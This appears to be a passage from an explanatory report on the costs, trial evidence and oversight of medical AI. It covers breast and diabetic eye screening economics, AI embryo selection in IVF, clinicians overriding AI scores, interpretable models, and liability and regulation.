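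A rise in recalls could cancel even this saving, because assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. One extra recall uses up the time saved on 60 films, so the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more radiologist time than the AI saves. Such a large rise looks unlikely. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found no average change in recalls with AI. The upper end of the confidence interval was a 15% relative increase, which would raise Norway's rate by only about half a percentage point.

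### The cost of each error removed

A hospital can estimate what it pays for each corrected error by dividing the cost of review by the number of errors clinicians correct. Suppose a clinician who costs $150 an hour spends two minutes on each of 1,000 AI outputs. The review takes about 33 hours and costs $5,000. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician corrects 60% of its errors, the review corrects 30 errors at about $167 each. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the same review corrects three errors at about $1,667 each.

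These figures assume that the clinician never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If the clinician does so in 1% of cases where the AI was right, the results are:

| AI error rate | Errors caught | Cost per error caught | Errors added | Net errors removed | Cost per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | $167 | 9.5 | 20.5 | $244 |
| 2% | 12 | $417 | 9.8 | 2.2 | $2,273 |
| 0.5% | 3 | $1,667 | 10 | −7 | No errors removed |

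In the last row, the hospital pays $5,000 for review and ends up with seven more errors than it started with. If it counted only the errors caught, it would calculate a cost of $1,667 for each one.

If the delay from review costs each patient an average of $3 in lost time or worsening illness, the total cost rises to $8,000, and the cost per net error removed at a 5% error rate rises to $390. The actual effect of delay varies widely, since most patients can wait a day for a result with little harm, but a patient with a blood clot in the lungs may die during the wait.

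The harm from severe errors can far exceed all of these sums. Suppose that one error in 30 is severe and causes $100,000 of harm. At a 5% AI error rate, the clinician prevents about $100,000 of harm and causes about $32,000, so the review is easily worth its $5,000 cost. At 0.5%, the clinician prevents $10,000 of harm but causes $33,000. The review would then do more harm than good even if it were free, unless the errors the clinician adds are much milder than the ones the clinician catches.

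In the German study PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 films tagged as normal, which allows a rough estimate of the cost per cancer found. If two readers each spent the reported average of 39 seconds on every film, the reading took about 3,400 hours. Assessing the 1,905 women they recalled, at the Norwegian figure of an hour each, adds another 1,900. At $150 an hour, the radiologists' time cost nearly $40,000 for each cancer found, before the cost of any biopsies.

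### Economic studies of AI with and without review

Some economic studies compare reviewed and unreviewed AI directly. The clearest example comes from Singapore's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, compared human grading of eye photographs with two uses of AI. In one, the AI made every decision. In the other, a person checked only the photographs that the AI had called abnormal. Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, list the figures:

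| | Human grading | AI alone | AI with a human check of abnormal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost per patient | $77 | $66 | $62 |
| Sensitivity | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |

Review saves money here because the specialist appointments it avoids would cost more than the graders. Of every 1,000 people without the disease, AI alone would send 182 to a specialist, and human review reduces that to four. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* notes that the automated system's specificity had the most influence on the difference in cost, so a more specific AI could make review cost more than it saves. Review also doesn't help patients whose disease the AI misses, because nobody looks at the photographs it classifies as normal.

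Two models of breast screening from 2026 disagree about whether AI alone saves money. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, simulated women from the age of 50 until death. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, followed a simulated group for 50 years. Both compared new arrangements with two human readers:

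| | Two readers | One reader and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: change in cost per woman | – | −£31 | −£160 |
| UK: breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women | 1,545 | 1,506 | 1,535 |
| Singapore: change in cost per woman | – | −SGD 32 | +SGD 135 |
| Singapore: false positives per 10,000 women | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |

False alarms explain most of the disagreement. The AI in the Singapore model has a specificity of only 89.3%, so it more than doubles the number of women who need further tests. The UK model's accuracy figures come from the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists discussed the films the AI had flagged before deciding whom to recall. Its figures for "AI alone" therefore reflect a human check on positive results, similar to the one in the cheapest option in the eye-screening study.

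In the UK model, keeping one human reader alongside the AI costs £128 more per woman than using AI alone and prevents 29 more deaths per 100,000 women, which works out to about £440,000 per death prevented. Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The reader costs about £1.3 million per QALY, while the model's threshold for good value is £20,000. However, the estimated health effect of AI alone is very uncertain, and its confidence interval runs from a clear loss to a clear gain.

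The result also depends on a surprisingly high cost for human reading. Hill and Roadevin put the staff cost at £25.11 per reading and the AI's cost at £5.91. The staff figure includes arbitration and adjustments for workload and temporary staff, but at Norway's one minute per reading it would come to about £1,500 an hour. If a human reading cost £5, replacing it with AI would save nothing. When Hill and Roadevin doubled the AI's cost, AI alone was still the best value.

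Goh, Lim and colleagues favour keeping a radiologist, partly because false alarms cause distress, but their figures make AI alone look better than that recommendation suggests. In their model, AI alone produces 56 more QALYs per 10,000 women than AI with a radiologist, at about SGD 30,000 per additional QALY, which is below the SGD 50,000 they treat as acceptable. AI alone also detects 80.5% of cancers, compared with 71.5% when a radiologist reviews its results. The 93 detections that the London arbitrators overruled show how review could lower the detection rate.

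All of these are models, and their prices may leave out many costs. Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 economic studies of AI eye screening and found that few counted the cost of software failures, outages or repeated photographs. About a third of the studies reported financial ties to AI companies.

### Patients seen per hour without a specialist

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, measured what happened in a working clinic when some patients no longer saw a specialist. The trial took place at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, and tested the software formerly called IDx-DR, whose maker employed some of the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to two arrangements. In both, the AI examined photographs of eligible diabetic patients'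 eyes. On control days, every patient then saw a specialist, while on the other days, patients whom the AI cleared went home without seeing one.

On days when the AI could clear patients, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days. For all patients, including those without diabetes, the increase was about 20%. The gain came from the 331 patients whom the AI cleared. Specialists saw diabetic patients at the same rate on both kinds of day, 1.12 an hour (858 patients in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on control days).

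Some of those patients probably had eye disease. Measured against a human grader's readings, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%, which implies that it missed the disease in about six of the 331. Patients the AI cleared were advised to have another eye examination in three months, instead of the usual 12 months. The saving also includes the cost of the whole specialist appointment, in which the doctor examines the eye directly. The trial did not test a quick human check of the photographs, which would have cost much less than an appointment.

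The software returns a result within a minute of receiving usable photographs, so staff can also explain the next step while the patient is still in the clinic. If a person grades the photographs later, the patient has already gone home. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a systematic review, found that more patients attend their referral appointments after AI screening. Leigh and colleagues describe a US model of low-income patients that assumed 54.9% would attend after AI screening and 11.5% after manual screening. At those rates, even a perfect human grader would get fewer patients to treatment than an AI that missed a tenth of them. Most economic studies assume equal attendance, so they may underestimate the cost of a delayed check.

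### Who benefits from the time saved

The Bangladeshi clinic had far more patients than it could see and no appointment system, so other patients immediately took up the time the AI freed. That helped people who would otherwise have gone without care, but it did not give anyone a longer consultation or let the specialists go home earlier. Abramoff and colleagues chose such a clinic because, where patients have appointments, the gain depends on whether someone schedules more appointments.

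A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 112 seconds on each, as in ALLIANCE, frees about 37 minutes. If the number of appointments stays the same, the doctor can spend almost two more minutes with each patient or check the AI's answers more carefully. If the clinic adds two 15-minute appointments, they take up 30 of those minutes, and the doctor has two more AI answers to check. A clinic that is paid per visit or has a long waiting list has a strong reason to add the appointments.

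The remaining work may also become harder. Among trial participants in Bangladesh who saw a specialist, the average severity score for eye disease was 2.80 on AI days and 1.06 on control days, because most of the healthy patients went home after the AI screening. Specialists would do fewer quick, reassuring examinations and see mostly people with eye disease.

Forecasts that AI will save large amounts of radiologists' time mostly assume less review. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) predicts that AI will reduce radiologists' working time by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%. The estimate assumes that half of mammograms and 40% of X-rays will no longer need a human reader. It also assumes that software that marks findings for a radiologist to check will save only 5% of the time spent on X-rays and none on other images. A hospital that keeps case-by-case review should therefore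 not expect to save a third of its radiologists' time.

So far, AI does not seem to have made radiologists less exhausted. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found that 40.9% of those who used AI met the definition of burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who did not. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) adds that the association was stronger with greater AI use, and that radiologists who combined AI with a high workload had an additional risk. A survey at a single point in time can't show that AI caused the difference, and the busiest hospitals may have been the first to buy it. The gap is also small, but if AI were saving radiologists much time, its users should have been less burnt out than non-users.

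## Oversight in infertility diagnosis and embryo selection

In breast screening, a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Infertility care often lacks this confirmation, so it is much harder to tell whether a clinician's check helps.

Doctors usually investigate infertility after a couple has tried to conceive for a year. A laboratory examines the man's semen, while blood tests and scans show whether the woman is ovulating and whether her uterus and fallopian tubes look normal. These tests often find no cause. In *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024) reported that about 38% of the couples in their trial had unexplained infertility.

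Many couples go on to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The woman takes hormones to grow several follicles, the fluid-filled sacs in which eggs mature. When the follicles are large enough, a "trigger" injection brings the eggs to maturity, and a doctor collects them. An embryologist fertilises the eggs in the laboratory and grows the embryos for five or six days, until they are blastocysts. The clinic then usually transfers one embryo to the uterus and freezes the other usable ones. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reports that about a third of cycles end in a live birth, and that the share of IVF professionals who use AI rose from 24.8% in 2022 to 53.2% in 2025.

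### Semen analysis and the search for rare sperm

Semen-analysis software measures how many sperm a sample contains and how many of them swim. A technician can check the result by counting sperm under a microscope. Early programs often counted debris as motionless sperm, which made the count too high and the share of swimmers too low. According to the World Health Organization's 2021 laboratory manual, newer programs that use fluorescent dyes and detect tails can measure both accurately.

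Software's assessments of sperm shape match people's less closely, partly because people disagree with each other. The dyes that show a sperm's shape also make it unusable, so an AI that could judge live, undyed sperm would help embryologists choose one to inject into an egg. The evidence for this benefit is thin. Chang lists a study of 102 couples at one clinic in which AI selection raised the share of embryos that became blastocysts by about 10%, but the study has no data on live births.

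Some men have so few sperm that a technician can search a sample for hours and find none. Columbia University's STAR system (Sperm Tracking and Recovery) passes the sample through a narrow channel, photographs it, and uses AI to spot sperm and separate them from the fluid. An embryologist then examines the recovered cells and decides whether to use them. In 2025 the Columbia team reported in *The Lancet* that STAR had scanned 2.5 million images of one man's sample in about two hours and recovered sperm that led to two embryos and a pregnancy.

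An embryologist can see under the microscope when STAR has recovered debris instead of sperm, but nobody will search 2.5 million images for a sperm it missed. If that was the only sperm in the sample, the couple may turn to surgery or donor sperm. One pregnancy can't show how often STAR misses sperm, but a laboratory could measure this by adding a known number of sperm to a sample that has none. That test would give a clinic more information than having a person review each result.

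### Follicle measurement and the trigger injection

During hormone treatment, a clinician uses ultrasound to measure the follicles every few days. Software outlines the follicles it detects and reports their sizes, and the clinician can compare the outlines with the scan. Chang describes a test of one such program, FOLLISCAN, on 5,508 scans from 1,689 patients in four countries. The program made the work about 2.5 times as fast, and 98.2% of the follicles it marked were real. Its F1 score, which combines false detections with misses, was 93.3%. If both figures cover the same follicles, it missed about one in nine. A missed follicle should be easier to notice than a missed tumour, because it appears on the scan as a dark shape without an outline.

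Advice about when to give the trigger injection is harder to check. If the doctor gives it too early, many eggs will be immature, and if too late, some will be overmature. AI models trained on past cycles predict how many mature eggs a patient would produce with the injection today or tomorrow, and the doctor decides. In studies of old records, the models' timing looked better than the doctors'. But each woman had the injection on only one day, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened on the other. Chang also lists a comparison of 291 patients in which another measuring program, CycleClarity, was associated with about one more mature egg per patient, a difference that could be due to chance.

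### How images of an embryo become a score

Embryologists usually grade a blastocyst by how far it has expanded and by the quality of its inner cell mass, which becomes the fetus, and its outer layer, which becomes part of the placenta. On the widely used Gardner scale, 4AA means an expanded blastocyst in which both are good. The grades depend on judgment. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose one embryo in each of 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases.

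Some AI programs score a single photograph. Others use time-lapse film from an incubator with a built-in camera, so that nobody has to take the embryo out to look at it. iDAScore, a program made by Vitrolife, turns the film into a score as follows, according to Illingworth and colleagues:

1. The software takes 128 small images of the embryo, from 12 to 140 hours after fertilisation.
2. A neural network looks for patterns within and between neighbouring images, so it can respond to how the embryo changes as well as how it looks.
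3. Another network combines these patterns across the whole film.
4. The software outputs a score of up to 9.9 for each embryo, and the embryo with the highest score goes first.

*Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* (Maresca, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) explains that older programs used measurements that researchers had chosen, such as the time at which an embryo reached five cells. iDAScore learns from past embryos without being told which features matter, and gives higher scores to embryos that resemble successful ones.

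Its developers had data on 115,832 embryos, but clinics had transferred and recorded the results for only 14,644 of them. Nobody knows whether the other 87% could have led to a pregnancy.

### Early comparisons of AI and embryologists

Salih, Austin and colleagues (2023), in *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, reviewed 20 studies published up to January 2022. The AI models did better than embryologists on every kind of task:

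| Task and information | Median accuracy, AI | Median accuracy, embryologists |
|---|---|---|
| Grading an embryo's appearance | 75.5% | 65.4% |
| Predicting pregnancy from patient records | 77.8% | 64% |
| Predicting pregnancy from images and records | 81.5% | 51% |

None of the studies tested its AI prospectively in a clinic. The grading studies compared the AI's grades with an embryologist's, so the reported accuracy measures agreement with embryologists and doesn't show how well the AI picked embryos that led to babies.

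Wygocki, Gilewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection*, criticise an earlier model that appeared to be excellent at predicting pregnancy. Its developers had counted embryos that were never transferred as failures, and these made up about 90% of the data. Embryologists had probably already rejected most of them, so the model could score well by recognising obviously poor embryos. After a correction for this and other problems, its accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than chance.

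Wygocki and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the AI they tested, asked the AI and 20 embryologists to pick the successful embryo from each of 1,681 pairs. In each pair, one embryo had led to a pregnancy or birth and the other had not. The AI was right 70.1% of the time and the embryologists 67.7% on average. A majority vote of all 20 embryologists was right 69.5% of the time, about as often as the AI, but no clinic could assemble such a panel for each patient.

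The AI agreed with an embryologist about as often (81.5%) as two embryologists agreed with each other (80.6%). An embryologist who reviews the AI's choice by looking at the same image will probably share many of its mistakes.

Results from this quiz may not carry over to practice, because the two embryos in a pair came from the same clinic but not necessarily from the same patient, whereas an embryologist has to choose among one patient's embryos. Maresca and colleagues stress that this choice is what matters. An AI that takes the woman's age into account will give higher scores to embryos from younger women, which are more likely to succeed, and so do well when researchers compare embryos from different women. But age can't help to choose between two embryos from the same woman.

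### Randomized trials of embryo selection

Illingworth and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of deep learning for choosing embryos. Fourteen clinics in Australia and Europe enrolled 1,066 women, each with at least two early blastocysts. An embryologist chose an embryo for every woman, using Gardner grades and a fixed set of rules, before the clinic learned which group she was in. The clinic then transferred the embryologist's choice in one group and the embryo with the highest AI score (iDAScore) in the other, even if the embryologist had chosen a different one. The trial therefore compared AI alone with embryologists alone.

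The researchers could not show, as they had hoped, that using AI would lower the pregnancy rate by no more than five percentage points. The rate was 46.5% with AI and 48.2% with embryologists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points lower with AI to 4.3 points higher, so the trial did not show that AI was worse either. The live birth rate was 39.8% with AI and 43.5% with embryologists, a difference that could also be due to chance.

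In a smaller test with 38 patients, choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds per patient with AI and 208 seconds without it. This saves an embryologist about three minutes per patient in a treatment that lasts weeks, and only if the embryologist does not also grade the embryos.

The difference of 1.7 points may understate the effect of following the AI when it and the embryologist disagree. In the AI group, both had picked the same embryo for 65.8% of patients, who would have had the same transfer in either group. Any effect of the AI's choices must therefore come from the other 34.2%. Among those patients alone, the loss of 1.7 points becomes about five, with a confidence interval from a loss of more than 20 points to a gain of more than ten. The trial does not establish whether a clinic should follow the AI or the embryologist when they disagree.

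Time-lapse imaging has not clearly raised birth rates either. In a trial reported by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2024), the live birth rate was 33.7% when embryologists used scores from a time-lapse system, 36.6% when they used ordinary grading with the same undisturbed incubation, and 33.0% with standard incubators. These differences were not significant.

The newer American trial LOTUS tested the AI software Embryo Predict with an embryologist in charge. Its results appear in a summary that the FDA (2026) published when it cleared the software. At seven clinics, embryologists first decided which embryos were suitable for transfer. In one group, they then chose between these embryos by appearance alone. In the other, they also saw the AI's scores and could either transfer the top-scoring embryo or override the AI.

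| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,066 | 283 |
| Could the embryologist override the AI? | No | Yes |
| Pregnancy rate with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnancy rate without AI | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference (confidence interval) | −1.7 points (−7.7 to 4.3) | +4.9 points (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Largest loss the trial would accept | 5 points | 10 points |

LOTUS met its target and the iDAScore trial missed its own, but the LOTUS target was easier. The LOTUS results are compatible with a loss of 5.7 points, so it would also have failed under the iDAScore trial's stricter limit. The FDA states that the data do not show better pregnancy outcomes with the software than with standard care. Scientific American mentions a small randomized trial from 2025 that found AI at least as good as traditional selection, but it is hard to rule out a loss of several points with a small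 trial.

The table can't show whether AI does better when an embryologist can override it, because neither trial compared the same AI with and without an embryologist's review. The trials also used different software and different patients. LOTUS included women whose embryos had passed a chromosome test, while the iDAScore trial excluded women who planned to have one, which probably explains some of the gap in pregnancy rates.

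The FDA cleared Embryo Predict only for embryos that an embryologist has already judged suitable. It cleared another program, CHLOE BLAST, on similar terms. Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST* describes the program's output as "adjunctive information" for use after the embryologist's assessment. Clinics that follow these instructions keep the human check but lose most of the time savings seen with iDAScore, because the embryologist still has to look at every embryo first.

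### What embryologists do with AI scores

In LOTUS, embryologists overrode the AI for 25 of 133 patients. In 12 of these cases, the embryo they chose had scored nearly as high as the AI's top embryo (within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the pregnancy rate was 75%. In the other 13, the gap was larger and the rate was 77%. Both rates were slightly above the 72% among patients who received the AI's first choice.

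The FDA's summary fairly concludes that the overrides had no apparent adverse effect, but 25 patients are too few to show that the overrides were harmless. Nineteen of them became pregnant, so the true pregnancy rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. The embryologists may also have overridden the AI mainly for patients with several excellent embryos, who were likely to become pregnant with any of them.

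Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, asked 61 embryologists to rank embryos with and without AI scores. Each of the 90 questions showed four embryos, only one of which had led to a pregnancy, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Embryologists put the successful embryo first in 38% of questions without AI and 50% with it, while the AI alone did so in 66%. As in the trials of doctors using language models, people did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone.

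Embryologists with up to five years' experience gained the most, improving from 37% to 52%, while senior colleagues improved from 40% to 50%. The junior group also trusted the scores more. The AI's developer ran this test online, and the AI's lead over embryologists was far larger than in the pairs studied by Wygocki and colleagues. Still, the test shows that embryologists will keep their own rankings even when the software is more accurate. Mrugacz, Mospinek and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice*, cite another study in which AI help improved embryologists' choices.

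Several studies have instead compared pregnancy rates when AI and embryologists agreed and when they disagreed. Martel and Franasiak (2026), in *Moving from subjectivity to standardization?*, discuss an analysis of 1,321 treatment cycles at one American clinic. The embryologist's choice matched the AI's in 58.6% of cycles, and experienced embryologists agreed with the AI more often. After adjustment for other differences, pregnancy was more likely when the two agreed.

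A clinic might take this as a reason to follow the AI, but the same pattern appears when the clinic does follow the AI:

| | Embryo transferred when they disagreed | Pregnancy rate, agreed | Pregnancy rate, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cases in a conference poster | Embryologist's choice | 54% | 44% |
| AI group of the iDAScore trial | AI's choice | 48.3% | 44.7% |

The poster's figures come from *Embryo selection Embryologist vs AI systems who does it better* (2025). Neither difference is strong evidence on its own, but together they suggest a simple explanation. When one embryo is clearly the best, the embryologist and the AI will both choose it, and it is likely to succeed. When they disagree, there may be no outstanding embryo to choose. If so, we can't tell from the lower pregnancy rate which of them was right.

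### The unknown outcome of the other embryo

Kim and colleagues point out that clinics can see whether an embryo leads to a pregnancy only if they select it. When a clinician overrides the AI, the patient receives a different embryo, so nobody can see what would have happened without the override.

Take an invented patient with two blastocysts. The AI gives embryo A a score of 9.1 and embryo B a score of 8.4. The embryologist grades A as 4BB and B as 4AA, overrides the AI, and transfers B. Suppose that the AI was right, and that A had a 50% chance of leading to a pregnancy and B a 45% chance. If the two chances are independent, there are four possibilities:

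| Which embryo would have led to a pregnancy? | Probability | What the clinic sees | Effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 22.5% | Pregnancy | None |
| Only B | 22.5% | Pregnancy | Gained a pregnancy |
| Only A | 27.5% | No pregnancy | Lost a pregnancy |
| Neither | 27.5% | No pregnancy | None |

If the patient becomes pregnant, the embryologist may feel vindicated, but whether or not she does, there is an even chance that A would have had the same result. After 100 overrides like this one, the embryologist would expect to see 45 pregnancies and could not tell that there would have been five more without the overrides. Embryologists therefore learn much less about their overrides from experience than a radiologist who could look up each patient's biopsy would.

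If the clinic froze A, it can transfer it later, but this gives only a partial answer. Most patients will come back for A only if B has failed. By then A will have been frozen and thawed, and conditions in the uterus may have changed.

The AI has the same problem. If it wrongly gives low scores to some type of embryo, a clinic that always follows it will rarely transfer one, so its records will contain few of the pregnancies that would expose the mistake. Overrides can supply this evidence. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) describes a Swedish study of more than 10,500 blastocysts. In that study, embryos with a good grade from the embryologist but a low score from the AI led to pregnancy in 42.8% of cases, compared with 46% for the clinic as a whole.

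For the same reason, researchers can't calculate a correction rate or a wrongful override rate for embryo selection. Both rates require knowing whether the AI was right in each case. Researchers can, however, compare average outcomes by randomly assigning patients to have either the AI's choice or the clinician's followed.

The most efficient way to do this would be to randomize only the patients for whom the AI and the embryologist disagree. If the true pregnancy rates in this group were 50% and 45%, a trial would need about 3,100 patients, three times as many as the iDAScore trial, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of disagreement in the iDAScore trial, clinics would have to screen about 9,100 patients to find them. A trial that randomized everyone would need about 27,000, because two-thirds of the patients would receive the same embryo in either group.

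Some predictions about embryos avoid this problem. CHLOE BLAST predicts on the third day whether an embryo will become a blastocyst, and an embryologist can check the prediction by leaving the embryo in the incubator for two more days. Innolitics lists a test on 703 embryos in which the software distinguished well between those that became blastocysts and those that did not. But becoming a blastocyst does not guarantee a pregnancy, so a correct prediction may still not help the patient.

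### How much the order matters

Choosing the wrong embryo first may only delay a pregnancy. Dirican argues that if a patient eventually receives all of her usable embryos, changing their order can't change her overall chance of a live birth. The invented patient has a 72.5% chance that at least one of her two embryos will work, whichever goes first. She would need an average of 1.5 transfers to become pregnant or run out of embryos if she started with A, and 1.55 if she started with B. For 100 such patients, the embryologist's override would add an average of five transfers in total.

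This assumes that patients continue treatment. Maresca and colleagues note that many couples stop after one or more failures, for emotional, financial or other reasons. For a couple who will try only once, the first choice decides the outcome. Time also matters more to a woman of 41 who may need another round of egg collection than to a woman of 30.

Discarding an embryo is a more serious decision than ranking it second, because the clinic can't undo it. In the iDAScore trial, no embryo was discarded because of a low score, so the trial did not test whether that is safe. The Swedish pregnancy rate of 42.8% is a good reason not to discard embryos on that basis. A clinic with limited time for human review would do better to have an embryologist check every embryo it plans to discard than reconsider the order of two good ones.

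Dirican expects embryologists to move from grading embryos to verifying the software's output and deciding unusual cases. Some checks are easy to justify because an embryologist can find the right answer in seconds, such as whether an image is out of focus, whether the software has cropped the wrong part of it, or whether the embryo belongs to another patient. Ranking a 4AA embryo above one with a higher score is harder to justify, because no quick check can show whether that decision is right.

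Embryologists can also use information that the AI lacks, such as chromosome test results. An embryo with the wrong number of chromosomes usually fails to implant or miscarries, but it can look healthy. Cimadomo and Fiorentino (2026), in *AI-based embryo ranking can match or improve traditional assessments*, found that every ranking based on appearance or development sometimes put such an embryo first, even when the patient had a normal one. Having a person or another AI review the same images would not solve this.

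### Interpretable models and the evidence of outcomes

Programs such as iDAScore output a score without reasons. Afnan and colleagues argued against using such programs in a 2021 paper, *Interpretable, not black-box, artificial intelligence should be used for embryo selection*. An interpretable model might, for example, add points for cells that divide on time and subtract points for cells of uneven size. An embryologist could then see why embryo A scored higher than embryo B and check whether the measurements were correct.

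Martel and Franasiak set out the main objections to black-box models. A clinic can't explain the choice of embryo to patients, who then have less say in it. Staff may not notice that a score depends on something irrelevant, and may not be able to find the fault when the software goes wrong. The model might also favour a trait that helps embryos to implant but causes health problems later, or one the parents would not have chosen. Martel and Franasiak conclude that embryologists should keep oversight of AI, preferably with interpretable models.

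The opposing view is that clinics should judge AI models by their outcomes. If a model led to more healthy babies in a good trial, most patients would probably want it, even if nobody could explain how it worked. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) wants AI models tested in real clinics, preferably in randomized trials. Trials can also settle some worries about models selecting for hidden traits. Researchers had feared that AI might favour male embryos, so Illingworth and colleagues compared the babies' sex. Boys made up 53.5% of babies in the AI group and 58.6% in the other, which was not a significant difference.

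Interpretability also doesn't guarantee better choices. Gardner grades are easy to explain, but experienced embryologists still disagree about which embryo to transfer. Martel and Franasiak describe a study of 250 patients who chose whether to use an interpretable AI. Its use was associated with more implantations but not with more live births. In other fields, clinicians have accepted wrong answers more readily when they came with a plausible explanation. An embryologist can confirm the software's statement that an embryo's cells are even without knowing whether that matters for this embryo.

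The argument from outcomes is stronger in principle, but its supporters do not yet have the results to back it. Neither the iDAScore trial nor LOTUS showed that AI leads to more pregnancies. Trials also test only the effects that researchers think to measure, and it would take decades to find out whether a model had selected embryos prone to poor health in middle age.

Outcomes are also a slow way to discover a fault. Suppose a clinic does 500 transfers a year with a pregnancy rate of 48%. If a new camera made the software miscount cells and the rate fell to 43%, the drop would still be within the range of chance after a full year. An embryologist who could see the software's cell counts might notice the error on the first day. When two models are about equally accurate, the best reason to prefer an interpretable one is that the reviewer can check its work without knowing which embryo would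 have become a baby.

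## Who is responsible when the AI or its reviewer is wrong

An embryologist who wrongly overrides the software will probably never find out, but in most other kinds of diagnosis the mistake eventually comes to light, and the patient or their family may sue. The law has traditionally held the clinician liable, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review. But if the clinician was reviewing an AI's answer, the software's developer and the hospital that uses it may also be at fault. How courts divide the blame affects both the compensation a patient can recover and how clinicians review the AI's answers.

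### What the rules require of the reviewer

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

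Neither article requires a clinician to approve every result. Article 14 calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so supervising the system could be enough for some products.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date for AI built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. The rules could change again before then, because the European Commission has proposed making medical-device law the main framework for AI medical devices (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

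In the United States, Congress exempted software from medical device regulation if it only informs clinicians and they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. According to Price, the FDA's 2022 interpretation also excluded software that was for urgent decisions or gave only one recommendation, because clinicians would tend to defer to it. Exempt software also had to give clinicians enough information to evaluate its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the restriction on single recommendations, and said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives only one where only one is clinically appropriate.

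The exemption in effect replaces the FDA's review with the doctor's. If a busy doctor accepts the top recommendation without evaluating it, as Price fears, neither the FDA nor the doctor has checked it.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health is not legally binding. Its first principle is that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It also recommends "human warranty", meaning human supervision at chosen points in a system's development and use. This is closer to auditing the software than to approving each answer.

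### Permission to act without case-by-case review

Some American regulators already let AI act without a clinician's approval in each case. IDx-DR can diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the photographs. Utah has an automated prescription-refill programme, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) lists among its sources. Renewing an existing prescription is a much narrower task than diagnosing a new illness.

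The same article, by Bihorac, describes a model bill that would go much further. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies whose AI can diagnose and treat patients without human supervision of each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and graduate from it if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not rule on an application within 90 days, the company would receive the provisional licence automatically. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

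The AMA also expects AI to take over some clinical functions. Its October 2026 framework would authorise a system to do a defined task once evidence showed that it performed well, but would not license it to practise medicine. Some members want a firmer limit. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the association in March, asks it to draft laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care.

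### The argument for a named clinician

Bihorac objects to licensing AI as a provider because a medical licence binds a person, whom regulators can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Under the Cicero bill, the state could fine the company or withdraw its licence, but software would make the decisions, and the company's medical director would not be automatically liable for them. When a named clinician is responsible, the patient knows whom to ask about what went wrong, and the clinician has a personal reason to check carefully because they can't pass the question on to a developer or committee.

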